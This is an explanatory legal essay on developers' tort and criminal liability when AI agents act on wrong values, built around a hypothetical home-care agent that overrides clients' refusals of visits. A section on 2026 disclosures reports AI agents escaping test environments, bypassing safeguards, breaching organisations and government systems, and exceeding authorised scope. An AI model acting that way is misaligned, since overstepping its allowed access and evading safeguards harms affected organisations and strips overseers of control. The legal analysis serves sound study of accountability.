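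On the instrumental view, an attitude to risk is just a strategy for getting other things, such as good dinners. On the intrinsic view, people also care about the risks themselves. A cautious person may find risk distressing, or she may see caution as part of who she is, so that a gamble taken on her behalf feels alien to her even if it succeeds.

Suppose you are fairly cautious and your financial adviser makes a bet that could have lost all your retirement savings. The bet pays off, and you have slightly more money than a safer investment would have earned. On the instrumental view you have lost nothing, but on the intrinsic view the adviser has deprived you of something, because you didn't want anyone to take such risks with your money. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that whether the adviser wronged you is a broader question, which might also depend on informed consent.

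They later apply the two views to developers' duties. On the intrinsic view, an AI agent harms a user if it "acts on a risk function that [she does] not endorse". On the instrumental view, it harms her only if it causes a loss, exposes her to danger, or creates an unreasonable probability of loss. Even the instrumental view is broader than the harm requirement, because it counts some risks as harms.

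Clatterbuck and colleagues write about attitudes to risk, whereas the home-care agent's rate also depends on how bad a fall and an unwelcome visit are. But the intrinsic view extends naturally to the rate. If the agent applies a rate of twenty and the client would have chosen fifty, the agent leaves her alone when the chance of a fall is one in thirty. Even if she is asleep in bed, on the intrinsic view the agent has harmed her, because it took a chance with her safety that she would have refused to take.

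The intrinsic view concerns what the client endorses, which may differ from what is morally right. If she approves a rate of twenty and the right rate is a hundred, the agent hasn't harmed her, on this view, by using twenty. The view therefore covers errors about clients' preferences and technical errors that move the agent away from a rate its clients accepted, but not purely moral errors.

### Torts that need no damage

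Some torts do not require damage, so Adar and Perry call it inaccurate to say that tort law in general requires harm. Entering someone's home without permission is trespass even if nothing is broken, and deliberately touching someone in a harmful or offensive way is battery even if it leaves no mark. Under the traditional common-law rule for libel, courts presume damage to reputation, so the claimant does not have to prove a loss.

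A carer who lets herself in after the client has refused a visit may be trespassing, and lifting the client out of bed against the client's will may be battery. The developer does not enter the home, but American law extends trespass to people who intentionally cause someone else to enter. A developer that knows its agent sends carers to clients who have refused them would find it hard to deny that it intended those entries. It could still argue that the client's care contract allowed welfare checks, or that the carer entered to prevent serious harm.

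Trespass and battery give people some protection against an agent that intrudes on them, but none against one that neglects them. Negligence and reckless endangerment protect better against neglect than against intrusion.

None of this means accepting the intrinsic view, because the wrong in trespass is the entry, whatever reasoning led to it. A carer who enters without permission or a lawful excuse is trespassing even if the agent sent her at the right rate, and an agent with terrible values commits no trespass by leaving a client alone. Libel similarly requires someone to communicate a damaging falsehood. The client might have a claim if the agent told the care company that she was confused and her refusals meant nothing, but not if it merely gave her refusals too little weight.

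### Damages for lost autonomy

Medical cases come closer to the intrinsic view, because a doctor who fails to explain a treatment takes a decision away from the patient even if the treatment goes well. Adar and Perry report that in *Daaka v. Carmel Hospital* (1999), Israel recognised "infringement of autonomy" as a harm in its own right. A patient could recover for it when a doctor's negligence denied her an informed decision but caused no other harm. But in 2018, an Israeli court reduced it to a kind of emotional harm.

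English courts have not gone as far. In *Rees v. Darlington* (2003), the House of Lords awarded £15,000 to a woman with severely impaired sight who had a healthy child after a careless sterilisation. The majority refused to award the cost of raising the child but accepted that she had lost the chance to live her life as she had planned.

*Shaw v. Kovac* (2017) tested whether a patient could recover for lost autonomy more generally. *Failure to obtain informed consent* (Mukith, 2017) describes how a surgeon advised an 86-year-old man, Mr Ewan, to have a relatively new type of heart-valve implant without properly explaining the risks. Mr Ewan died, and the parties settled on the basis that he would have refused the operation if he had known the risks, according to New Law Journal's *Damages* (2017). His estate recovered £15,000 for his pain and suffering, funeral costs and expenses, DAC Beachcroft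 reports. The estate also sought a separate sum for the invasion of his right to decide.

The Court of Appeal held that lost autonomy was neither a claim in its own right nor a separate item of damages, as Weightmans' *No damages for ‘loss of personal autonomy’* explains. NHS Resolution's *Case of note* says that the health service contested the claim because it could have set an adverse precedent and put more pressure on scarce resources. An AI developer could make the same argument about many more claims, since a flawed agent may override the choices of thousands of people in a week, while a hospital fails to inform patients one at a time.

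Ms Rees received £15,000 for a change to her family plans, while Mr Ewan's estate received nothing extra for a decision that led to his death. One difference is that the sum in *Rees* was for a loss that nothing else in her damages covered, whereas Mr Ewan's estate had already recovered for his injury. A client whose mornings are now filled with unwanted visits could say, like Ms Rees, that she can no longer live as she planned, but a client who slept through the agent's mistake could not.

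The client's knowledge also matters. The court in *Shaw* accepted that a patient may suffer more from knowing that someone overrode his right to choose, and that ordinary damages for suffering can reflect this. In both Israel and England, compensation for lost autonomy itself now depends largely on how the person feels about the loss. This fits the version of the intrinsic view in which people dislike the distress of risk, but not the version in which acting on her own attitudes is part of who the client is, because she can lose that without ever finding out.

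### Unequal treatment and *Mobley v. Workday*

In discrimination law, unequal treatment can be the injury. A rejected job applicant may have a claim even if she would not have got the job in a fair competition, although this may affect how much money she can recover. American law also prohibits some practices that disadvantage a protected group even if no one intended it (disparate impact). This makes discrimination law useful against AI systems, because developers may not know what preferences their systems have learned.

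The leading AI case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday, though not the employer, could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had plausibly given it their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims and kept the disparate impact claims.

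In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim, and more than 15,000 people have joined. She wrote, as quoted by HR Dive, that the applicants were alike because they were allegedly "required to compete on unequal footing". This describes an injury that happens when the software assesses someone, before anybody knows who will get the job.

The applicants have since asked to represent much larger classes based on race, sex, age and disability. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the rejection rate for Black applicants in their statistics is more than 18 standard deviations from the rate expected without discrimination. Courts often treat two or three standard deviations as enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

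On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed those classes and asked Judge Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features assessed the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, and that none of these people has shown an injury traceable to the company. It also says that 112 employers had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants describe the same rejections and silences from both groups. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

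Workday also challenges the age claims, arguing that the federal age-discrimination statute doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Judge Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

If the applicants win, they will have shown that a developer can be liable for what its system weighs, without proof that the developer intended harm. The home-care client could use the same approach if the agent had learned to override women's refusals more readily than men's, and if a discrimination statute covered her care. But her complaint would be about the difference in treatment, which the developer could remove by overriding men's refusals just as often, leaving women no better off. Discrimination law also protects only the characteristics that legislators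 have listed, and it doesn't help if the agent undervalues everyone's privacy equally.

### Acting on wrong values and merely having them

Workday's strongest point may be that some of the 15,000 were never screened using the features they are suing over. Biased software does not put an applicant on an unequal footing if the employer never turned it on. The home-care case needs a similar distinction between clients whom the agent has treated differently because of its wrong values and clients whom it would treat differently if the occasion arose.

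Suppose the clients accept the intended rate of twenty, but the agent acts as if the rate were two, so it overrides a refusal only when the chance of a fall is above one in two. Over three months, a client declines 60 visits. On 56 of those mornings the chance is below one in twenty, so an agent using twenty would also leave her alone. On one morning it is above one in two, so either agent would send a carer. On the other three mornings it is one in ten, and the actual agent sends nobody when it should have sent a carer. She was asleep each time and has lost nothing visible, but on the intrinsic view the agent has harmed her three times.

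A second client also declines 60 visits, and the chance is below one in twenty every time. The agent would leave her alone on a more dangerous morning too, but none occurs, so it treats her exactly as a sound agent would.

The example of the financial adviser suggests that the agent did not harm the second client every morning for 60 mornings, even if it acted on the wrong rate in every decision. In that example, you objected to the bet. If your adviser had been willing to gamble but bought only government bonds, he would have taken nothing from you. The second client can still complain that the agent put her at risk, but that complaint depends on the argument that risk is itself a harm.

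Courts already draw a similar line. In *TransUnion*, only the people whose misleading credit reports had reached outside businesses could claim. In the home-care case, an expert could draw it by rerunning the agent's records at the intended rate and counting the mornings when the decision changes. The expert would need to know which rate the client endorsed if the error was about preferences, and someone would have to decide which rate was right if the error was moral.

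### Whether every disagreement becomes a claim

The main objection to treating wrong values as an injury is that it would turn almost every disagreement with a product into a lawsuit. A navigation app that prefers motorways would count as injuring every driver who likes back roads. No single rate or menu of rates suits every home-care client, so any choice the developer made would eventually harm some of them.

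Fitting the agent to each client would not solve the problem. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that measurements of a person's attitude to risk vary with the method and the context. A person's attitudes may also conflict. They describe an investor who is cautious both about each investment and about how much money she will have when she retires. Safe investments suit the first kind of caution but will probably leave her poorer in old age. The 84-year-old may likewise both hate visits before noon and dread lying on the floor. Once a dispute begins, she also has a reason to remember whichever preference supports her claim.

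Consent could exclude many of these claims. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a user who makes an informed choice among agents takes some responsibility for the risks. But the care company chose the home-care agent, and the company's consent is not the client's. The client's own consent would also have limits. If she agreed to a rate of twenty, she could not complain when the agent applied it, but she could if it behaved as if the rate were two hundred.

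Disclosure is a weaker defence than consent, because someone may know an agent's record and have no way to avoid that agent. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that developers publish track records for agents with different attitudes to risk. The proposal is modelled on American retirement plans, which must show savers how each investment has performed over one, five and ten years. The home-care developer could publish how many refusals its agent overrides and how many falls it finds. A court could then reject complaints about anything in the published record, as long as the client had a real alternative, which she would not have if every care company in her area used the same agent.

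A court or legislature could also require the mismatch to be serious. Parliament did something similar for defamation in England in 2013, when it required claimants to show that a statement had caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. Such a threshold could exclude a client who gets one unwanted visit a year and include one whose refusals the agent almost always ignores. But if it required serious consequences as well as a large departure from what the client wanted, it would bring back much of the harm requirement.

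These limits make the idea more workable for technical errors and errors about preferences. They don't help a client who knows the rate and mistakenly approves of it. People can suffer unequal treatment without objecting to it. The daughter in Weatherson's example, whose father saved only for her brother's education, might have thought this was fair. If an employer treated her that way, a court could still find discrimination, because legislators have already decided that her sex should not count against her. They have not decided how many unwelcome visits are worth one fall found in time. A court would have to tell a satisfied client that the agent had injured her, and she would have to be the one to bring the claim.

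## What reasonable care and conscious disregard would mean for a developer

A court would have to say what the home-care developer should have done differently before finding the developer negligent. A conviction for recklessness would also require the prosecutor to show what the developer knew.

### Learned Hand's formula

The formula Adar and Perry use comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour while the man in charge was ashore, and it sank with its cargo. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of keeping someone aboard with the probability that the barge would break away multiplied by the loss if it did. He decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working day.

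Suppose the home-care developer could spend $300,000 on testing how its agent responds to refused visits and correcting any faults. This would cut the chance of a $40 million loss from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and so cut the expected loss from $800,000 to $200,000. The developer is careless if it refuses to spend $300,000 to reduce the expected loss by $600,000.

The developer doesn't need exact figures to see this, because the test is worth its price if it lowers the chance of the loss by more than 0.75 percentage points. The duty would not require a second test that cost another $300,000 and cut the chance from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, because that would reduce the expected loss by only $160,000. The developer could reasonably skip it, even though some clients might still be hurt.

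Courts often make the same comparison without using numbers. Fathom, an AI policy group, lists the likelihood of the harm, its severity and the burden of further precautions among the factors that courts consider. Driving at night is risky but not necessarily negligent, while speeding at night on a winding residential road may well be negligent.

Hand's formula is based only on the average loss. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate what this leaves out with two coin flips. In one, you win 10 or lose 1. In the other, you win 1,000,010 or lose 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but nearly everyone would see an important difference. Similarly, a 2 per cent chance of losing $40 million and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $8 billion both have an expected cost of $800,000. Under the formula, a developer would spend the same amount on preventing either, though a cautious person might spend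 more on preventing the second.

### When the loss has no agreed size

Now suppose the agent works as intended, and the developer is deciding whether to lower its threshold from a one-in-twenty chance of a fall to one in a hundred. Over a year, the change would lead to 30 more clients being found on the floor and 1,500 more unwelcome visits, or fifty for each additional fall found.

If finding one fall in time justifies more than fifty unwelcome visits, the developer has carelessly omitted a precaution. If it justifies fewer, the change would do more harm than good, and the developer was right to leave the threshold alone. Under Hand's formula, the court compares the burden with the loss, but the parties disagree about how the two compare.

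Juries already put a price on things nobody sells, such as the pain of a broken hip, and a court could similarly estimate how much people would pay to avoid an unwelcome visit. But that estimate would measure what clients prefer, and if their preferences are mistaken, the court's calculation would include the mistake.

A court can still use the formula to reject a rate outside the range that plausible moral views support, because it needn't decide which of those views is correct.

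### Ordinary care and professional custom

A court that cannot calculate whether a precaution was justified might ask what other developers do. How much weight it gives their practices depends on the standard of care. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) compares two standards that courts might use.

Under the ordinary standard, a developer must do what a reasonably prudent AI developer would do, even if most people in the field do less. Not knowing about a common technique is no excuse, even for an unpaid hobbyist. The standard doesn't require developers to apply new research that few people have put into practice. It also varies with the job, so a court might expect the person who designs a model to know as much as someone with a doctorate in machine learning, but expect less of the person who cleans the data.

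Doctors and lawyers are held to a standard of customary care, so they are liable only if they depart from an established practice in their profession. Where a profession has several schools of thought, following a minority school can be enough, even if the others strongly disagree. Choi thinks this standard arguably fits AI better, because practices are changing quickly and differ between uses. People have tried for years to define reasonable software development, but there is still little evidence that any one approach is safer than another. He adds that a customary standard would require experts to describe their industry's practices in court, and that courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable ones.

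There is some reason to expect AI developers to agree on methods, since the field is fairly small and its commercial systems use similar techniques. They seem less likely to agree on values. Choi points to the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which endorses broad principles such as safety, privacy and fairness but leaves thresholds to "human judgment".

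A customary-care standard would make a developer's choice of values easy to defend, because a developer could put either safety or privacy first and claim to follow a recognised school. Courts defer to doctors partly because doctors know more about medicine than jurors do. A machine-learning engineer knows more than a juror about reward signals, but not about how much an undisturbed morning matters to an 84-year-old. A court could reasonably apply the customary standard to how the developer trained and tested the agent, and the ordinary standard to the rate the developer chose.

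Even under the ordinary standard, courts may look mainly at existing practice. Weil observes that when the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects their questions about AI companies to be just as narrow.

An older decision by Hand gives courts some room to demand more than industry custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed the storm warnings. Most tug companies didn't supply receivers at the time, but Hand held the owners responsible anyway. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. Choi applies the same rule to AI, saying that following industry standards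 doesn't excuse a developer if the entire industry takes too little care.

This doesn't fully answer Weil, because radio receivers already existed and the owners could have bought them. The decision lets a court require a precaution that an industry has neglected, but not one that nobody has invented. Any developer could likewise test how the home-care agent responds to refusals, even if none does, but nobody has a comparable way to find the morally right rate.

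### What courts and the UK statement say about developers

Courts have had few chances to apply these standards to AI developers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that her son's dependency on a role-playing chatbot led to his suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her negligence claim to proceed. According to Fathom, the ruling relied on the allegation that the developers knew of the product's inherent risks and so created a foreseeable risk of harm by releasing it. At that stage the judge had to assume that the mother's factual allegations were true. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury has decided what a careful developer would have done.

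A pending California case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, raises the question of breach more directly. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports the claim that ChatGPT contributed to a young man's suicide and that OpenAI had a duty to put measures in place to protect vulnerable users. OpenAI says ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. If both accounts are accurate, the court may have to decide whether a safeguard that worked as designed but failed to protect him was good enough. The home-care developer could face a similar question if its agent warned the care company every time it left a client alone and nobody acted on the warnings.

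English lawyers have less case law but more guidance. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed panel under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement on unintended harm from AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, which does not bind courts. It concludes that the ordinary law of negligence can deal with AI.

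Whether a developer owes a duty of care depends partly on what it makes. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* says that the developer of a specialised application may owe one if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard for users to detect, and harmful. The home-care developer fits this description well, because a care company can't easily tell when the agent should have sent a carer and didn't, even though it can see when a carer made an unnecessary visit.

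The company that built the underlying general-purpose model, known as a foundation model, is unlikely to owe a duty of care over unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*. If the home-care agent undervalues safety because the foundation model does, and the home-care developer never checked, an injured client would probably have to sue the home-care developer or the care company rather than the foundation model's developer.

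The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticises the way powerful developers pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. It says those organisations often have fewer resources and are not best placed to spot risks. It argues that responsibility should rest with whoever can best prevent the harm. If a foundation model has a mistaken value, that may be the company that trained it.

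The taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm an AI system causes when acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, which quotes this passage, says the taskforce considers a developer unlikely to be liable for misuse by criminals unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer failed to use a power to stop the misuse.

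Developers might reply that they could not have foreseen what an autonomous system would do. Mandagere says that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system failed. Choi thinks that a developer remains responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls, and that the exact manner of injury doesn't matter if its general nature was foreseeable. On his view, it is enough that the home-care developer could have foreseen that the agent might leave someone on the floor. Under Mandagere's test, the developer could still argue that nobody would have predicted the particular quirk of training that made the agent do so.

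The taskforce expects courts to use industry guidance and expert evidence when deciding whether a duty was breached. Mandagere explains that when a system has learned its behaviour from data, courts will concentrate on the data the developer supplied and how it tested the outputs. Bristows' *Can AI be sued*, which describes the draft statement, adds the design of guardrails and whether anyone should have used AI for the task at all. That last question is broader than the ones Weil expects courts to ask. In the home-care case, an English court might consider whether a care company should let any machine override a client's refusal, whatever rate the machine uses.

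### Testing, defaults and the choice of values

Clatterbuck and colleagues' duty to test fits this approach. The home-care developer could give its agent thousands of simulated refusals with known chances of a fall and compare the agent's decisions with the intended rate. The developer could repeat the test after each update, because retraining can change the rate again.

A court could also examine the agent itself. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes treating an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of its makers' standard of care, its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, and its predictions as a proxy for foresight. The safety architecture is fairly persuasive evidence. If the agent records every refusal it overrides, refers doubtful cases to a person and lets the care company switch it off, somebody took care to build those features. An agent's goals are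 weaker evidence of what its developer wanted. If an agent learned a rate of two hundred by accident, that does not show that its developer intended clients to receive far too many visits, though it may show that nobody checked the rate.

Testing doesn't tell the developer which rate to choose when clients want different things. The developer could choose a cautious default. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite strong evidence that most people are somewhat averse to risk in most situations, so caution is a sensible guess for a client whose attitude nobody has measured.

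Whether that guess is good enough depends on the agent's role. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish agents that act as a user's proxy, and so should copy her attitude to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitude to risk the developer should set or closely limit. A cautious default suits a tool better than a proxy, because a proxy that refuses risks its user would take represents her poorly. Caution can also defeat its own purpose. In their example, an investor who makes many safe choices is likely to end up poorer in retirement.

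The home-care agent also has no setting that is cautious about both falls and privacy. Most people would agree that a broken hip is worse than an interrupted morning, but that doesn't make sending more carers the cautious choice. The developer would still need to know whether a broken hip is fifty times worse or five thousand times worse.

The developer can still be careful about how it chooses the rate. It could interview clients away from their relatives, ask nurses what rate they would use and why, record its reasons, and let each client change the setting. A court could judge whether the developer took these steps even if the court did not know the right rate. The home-care developer would have little excuse for omitting them, since a few dozen interviews would cost far less than the $300,000 test.

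Causation is hard to prove when the duty is to follow a careful process. Suppose the developer consulted nobody, chose a rate of twenty, and left a client on the floor when the chance of a fall was one in thirty. The client would have to show that proper consultation would have led the developer to choose a rate above thirty. If the developer persuades the court that it would still have chosen twenty after consulting everyone, its carelessness did not cause the harm.

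English law sometimes relaxes the ordinary test of causation. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), it was scientifically impossible to prove which defendant had caused the illness, so the court accepted proof that a breach had materially increased the risk. The taskforce suggests that the opacity of AI might lead courts to adapt the causation test similarly. But the uncertainty about the home-care consultation is about what a group of managers would have decided after a conversation they never had, not about the AI's opacity, and courts usually resolve that kind of question on ordinary evidence.

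### What a reckless developer has to know

Recklessness requires the developer to have been aware of the risk. A developer can be aware of a risk even if it can't predict what its agent will do. It may know that training often produces rates nobody intended, and that nobody has measured this agent's rate. This is a problem for the argument Krook describes, that developers can't be responsible for what an AI agent does because they can't predict it.

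That developer resembles a driver who has never had his brakes checked, whom Clatterbuck and colleagues call negligent. Whether the driver is also reckless depends on how much he knows. Knowing vaguely that brakes sometimes fail probably doesn't count as being aware of a substantial risk. If nine of the developer's last ten agents needed correction before release, and it released the eleventh without checking it, a prosecutor would have a much better case for recklessness.

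When a developer deliberately sets the threshold at which an agent overrides a client's refusal of help, the developer's awareness of the risk is easy to prove. If the threshold is a 5 per cent chance that the client has fallen, the agent will respect a refusal when the chance is 4 per cent. Over 10,000 such refusals, about 400 clients will have fallen and will get no help. The developer could calculate this before release, and a careful one would. It would be harder to prove that the risk was unjustifiable.

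Under the usual reading of the Model Penal Code, the defendant has to know about the risk but doesn't have to agree that it is unjustifiable, because the jury decides that. Sincerity would therefore be no defence for a developer that believed old people should learn to get up by themselves, just as Harman refuses to excuse Max. But the jury would compare the developer with a law-abiding person. If nearly everyone approves of a rate of twenty, releasing an agent that uses it is not a gross deviation, even if twenty is wrong. The law of recklessness can therefore reach eccentric moral views that endanger people, but it can do little about mistakes that most people share.

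Some developers openly admit that their values may be wrong, as Askell and colleagues do. This admission would be poor evidence of recklessness, since any thoughtful person could say the same of her moral views. Reckless endangerment requires awareness of a danger of death or serious injury, and the admission doesn't identify anyone who is in danger. But if a nurse wrote to the home-care developer that, at a rate of twenty, clients with a history of falls would lie injured overnight, her letter would be evidence that the developer knew about a physical risk.

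### What developers disclosed in 2026

In 2026, AI companies published an unusual amount about things their systems had done against the companies' wishes. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

Developers had disclosed several such incidents. On 30 July Anthropic said that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly. In August OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. In September it disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, and paused training of its latest models.

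On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' account of that report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Recklessness depends on what a developer knew when it acted. OpenAI's August report shows what the company had learned by then, but it doesn't prove that anyone there expected the attack in July. Test results from before the attack would be better evidence. If many of the losses of control that California alleges came before July, the state could argue that the company already knew the danger. If most came afterwards, they would be more relevant to any later incident.

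A disclosure also changes what other companies should know. After the summer of 2026, a developer running similar tests would find it hard to argue that an escape was unforeseeable, which would help prove negligence if one of its agents then hurt somebody. Proving recklessness would require evidence about that developer in particular, such as emails showing that its engineers had read the reports and changed nothing.

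OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the risk it found in testing, which is close to the opposite of conscious disregard, at least towards the public. But if it later released a successor that behaved in the same way, a claimant could use the Astra results to show that the company understood the problem. Shelving a release also does not protect anyone from a model that the company keeps using internally. The Commons committee treats controls on internal use as one of the gaps in UK regulation.

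These disclosures all describe technical errors, in which agents did things their developers had not wanted. They are much weaker evidence about a system that faithfully follows a morally wrong specification.

### How testing can increase a developer's exposure

If knowledge can turn negligence into recklessness, a developer might prefer not to know about a flaw. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the home-care agent has a flaw that would injure 100 clients, at a cost of $200,000 each. A $300,000 test would be certain to find the flaw, and repairing it would cost $8 million. The developer should run the test, because testing and repairing the flaw if it is found would cost an expected $1.1 million and prevent $2 million of expected harm.

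Suppose also that the developer would owe $15 million in punitive damages if it found the flaw and released the agent anyway, but none if it had never looked. The table gives the developer's expected costs.

| What the developer does | If all 100 injured clients claim | If only 25 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Releases without testing | $2 million | $500,000 |
| Tests, and repairs any flaw | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |
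| Tests, and releases the agent with any flaw it finds | $3.8 million | $2.3 million |

If every family sues, the developer saves money by testing. If three-quarters of the families blame old age and never sue, it saves $600,000 by not testing. The punitive damages strengthen the incentive not to test. Without them, a developer that tested and left the flaw in place would expect to pay $800,000, only $300,000 more than one that never tested.

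The UK statement raises a similar problem about repairs. A&O Shearman reports that an application developer may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has previously issued updates to deal with risks. The firm finds this somewhat surprising, because a developer might avoid the duty by leaving its customers with a dangerous product. *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023) gives the taskforce's view some support. In that case, the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that developers who actively corrected cryptocurrency software owed duties to people who said they had lost their coins to theft.

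A&O Shearman expects other incentives to outweigh the incentive to withhold an update. If a court finds that the developer owed a duty anyway, failing to issue the update could be a breach. Leaving the flaw in place also makes an injury, and therefore a lawsuit, more likely. These incentives are stronger when victims usually sue than when they rarely discover what happened.

Other rules also limit what a developer gains by not knowing. Negligence does not depend on what the developer knew, so a client can argue that the developer should have run the test. Failing to keep records can also hurt the developer's case. Mandagere cites *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), which supports reading a claimant's evidence generously, and a defendant's critically, when the defendant's breach has made the facts hard to prove. The taskforce suggests that courts might do this if a developer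 failed to record inputs it should have recorded.

When an offence requires knowledge of a fact, the Model Penal Code treats a person as knowing it if he was aware of a high probability that it was true, unless he actually believed that it wasn't. A developer that strongly suspected a flaw and cancelled the test to avoid confirming it could therefore still be treated as knowing about the flaw. The rule would not cover the developer in the example, which thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a flaw.

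The most direct remedy is to make ignorance more expensive. In the example, a penalty of more than $600,000 for releasing the agent untested would make testing the cheaper choice even if only 25 clients made claims. Statutory duties to evaluate models and report incidents work this way.

### Why a known risk may still be justified

A developer that knowingly takes a risk is not reckless if it has a good enough reason. Suppose two developers each find a flaw in their agent that will cause 100 serious injuries a year. Tests show that each agent will also prevent 300 that human schedulers would have allowed. Repairing the flaw would take a month.

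One developer releases the agent immediately, tells the care companies about the flaw, asks them to check on the clients most at risk, and starts repairing the flaw. Delaying the release by a month would have led to about 17 more injuries, so this developer has a good argument that the risk was justified. The other developer releases the agent to win a contract, tells nobody about the flaw and leaves it in place. It knows no more than the first developer, but it can justify only the release, not its silence about the flaw or its decision not to repair it.

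The tests help a careful developer, because without them it could not show that its agent prevents more injuries than it causes. Warning the care companies also helps, because it reduces the risk as well as recording it. A developer that has tested its agent and acted on the results may be in a better position than one that can only say it didn't know.

A careful developer still takes some legal risk by writing candidly about possible harm. A jury would read its internal messages after hearing from a client who spent a night on the kitchen floor, and a sentence such as "we know some of them will be hurt" would sound callous even in a sensible memo. The developer's lawyers might advise its engineers to write less down, which would make the next version of the system harder to correct.

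Tests give less protection when the doubt is moral. Suppose the developer asks five nurses about its rate of twenty, and two say it leaves too many people on the floor. The developer considers their reasons, disagrees and keeps the rate. It has been more careful than a developer that asked nobody, but it now has a written record of two experts objecting before anyone was hurt. It could run another test if the objection were about the machinery, but it has no test for how much an undisturbed morning is worth. Its only defense is to give its reasons, which the jury may not accept.
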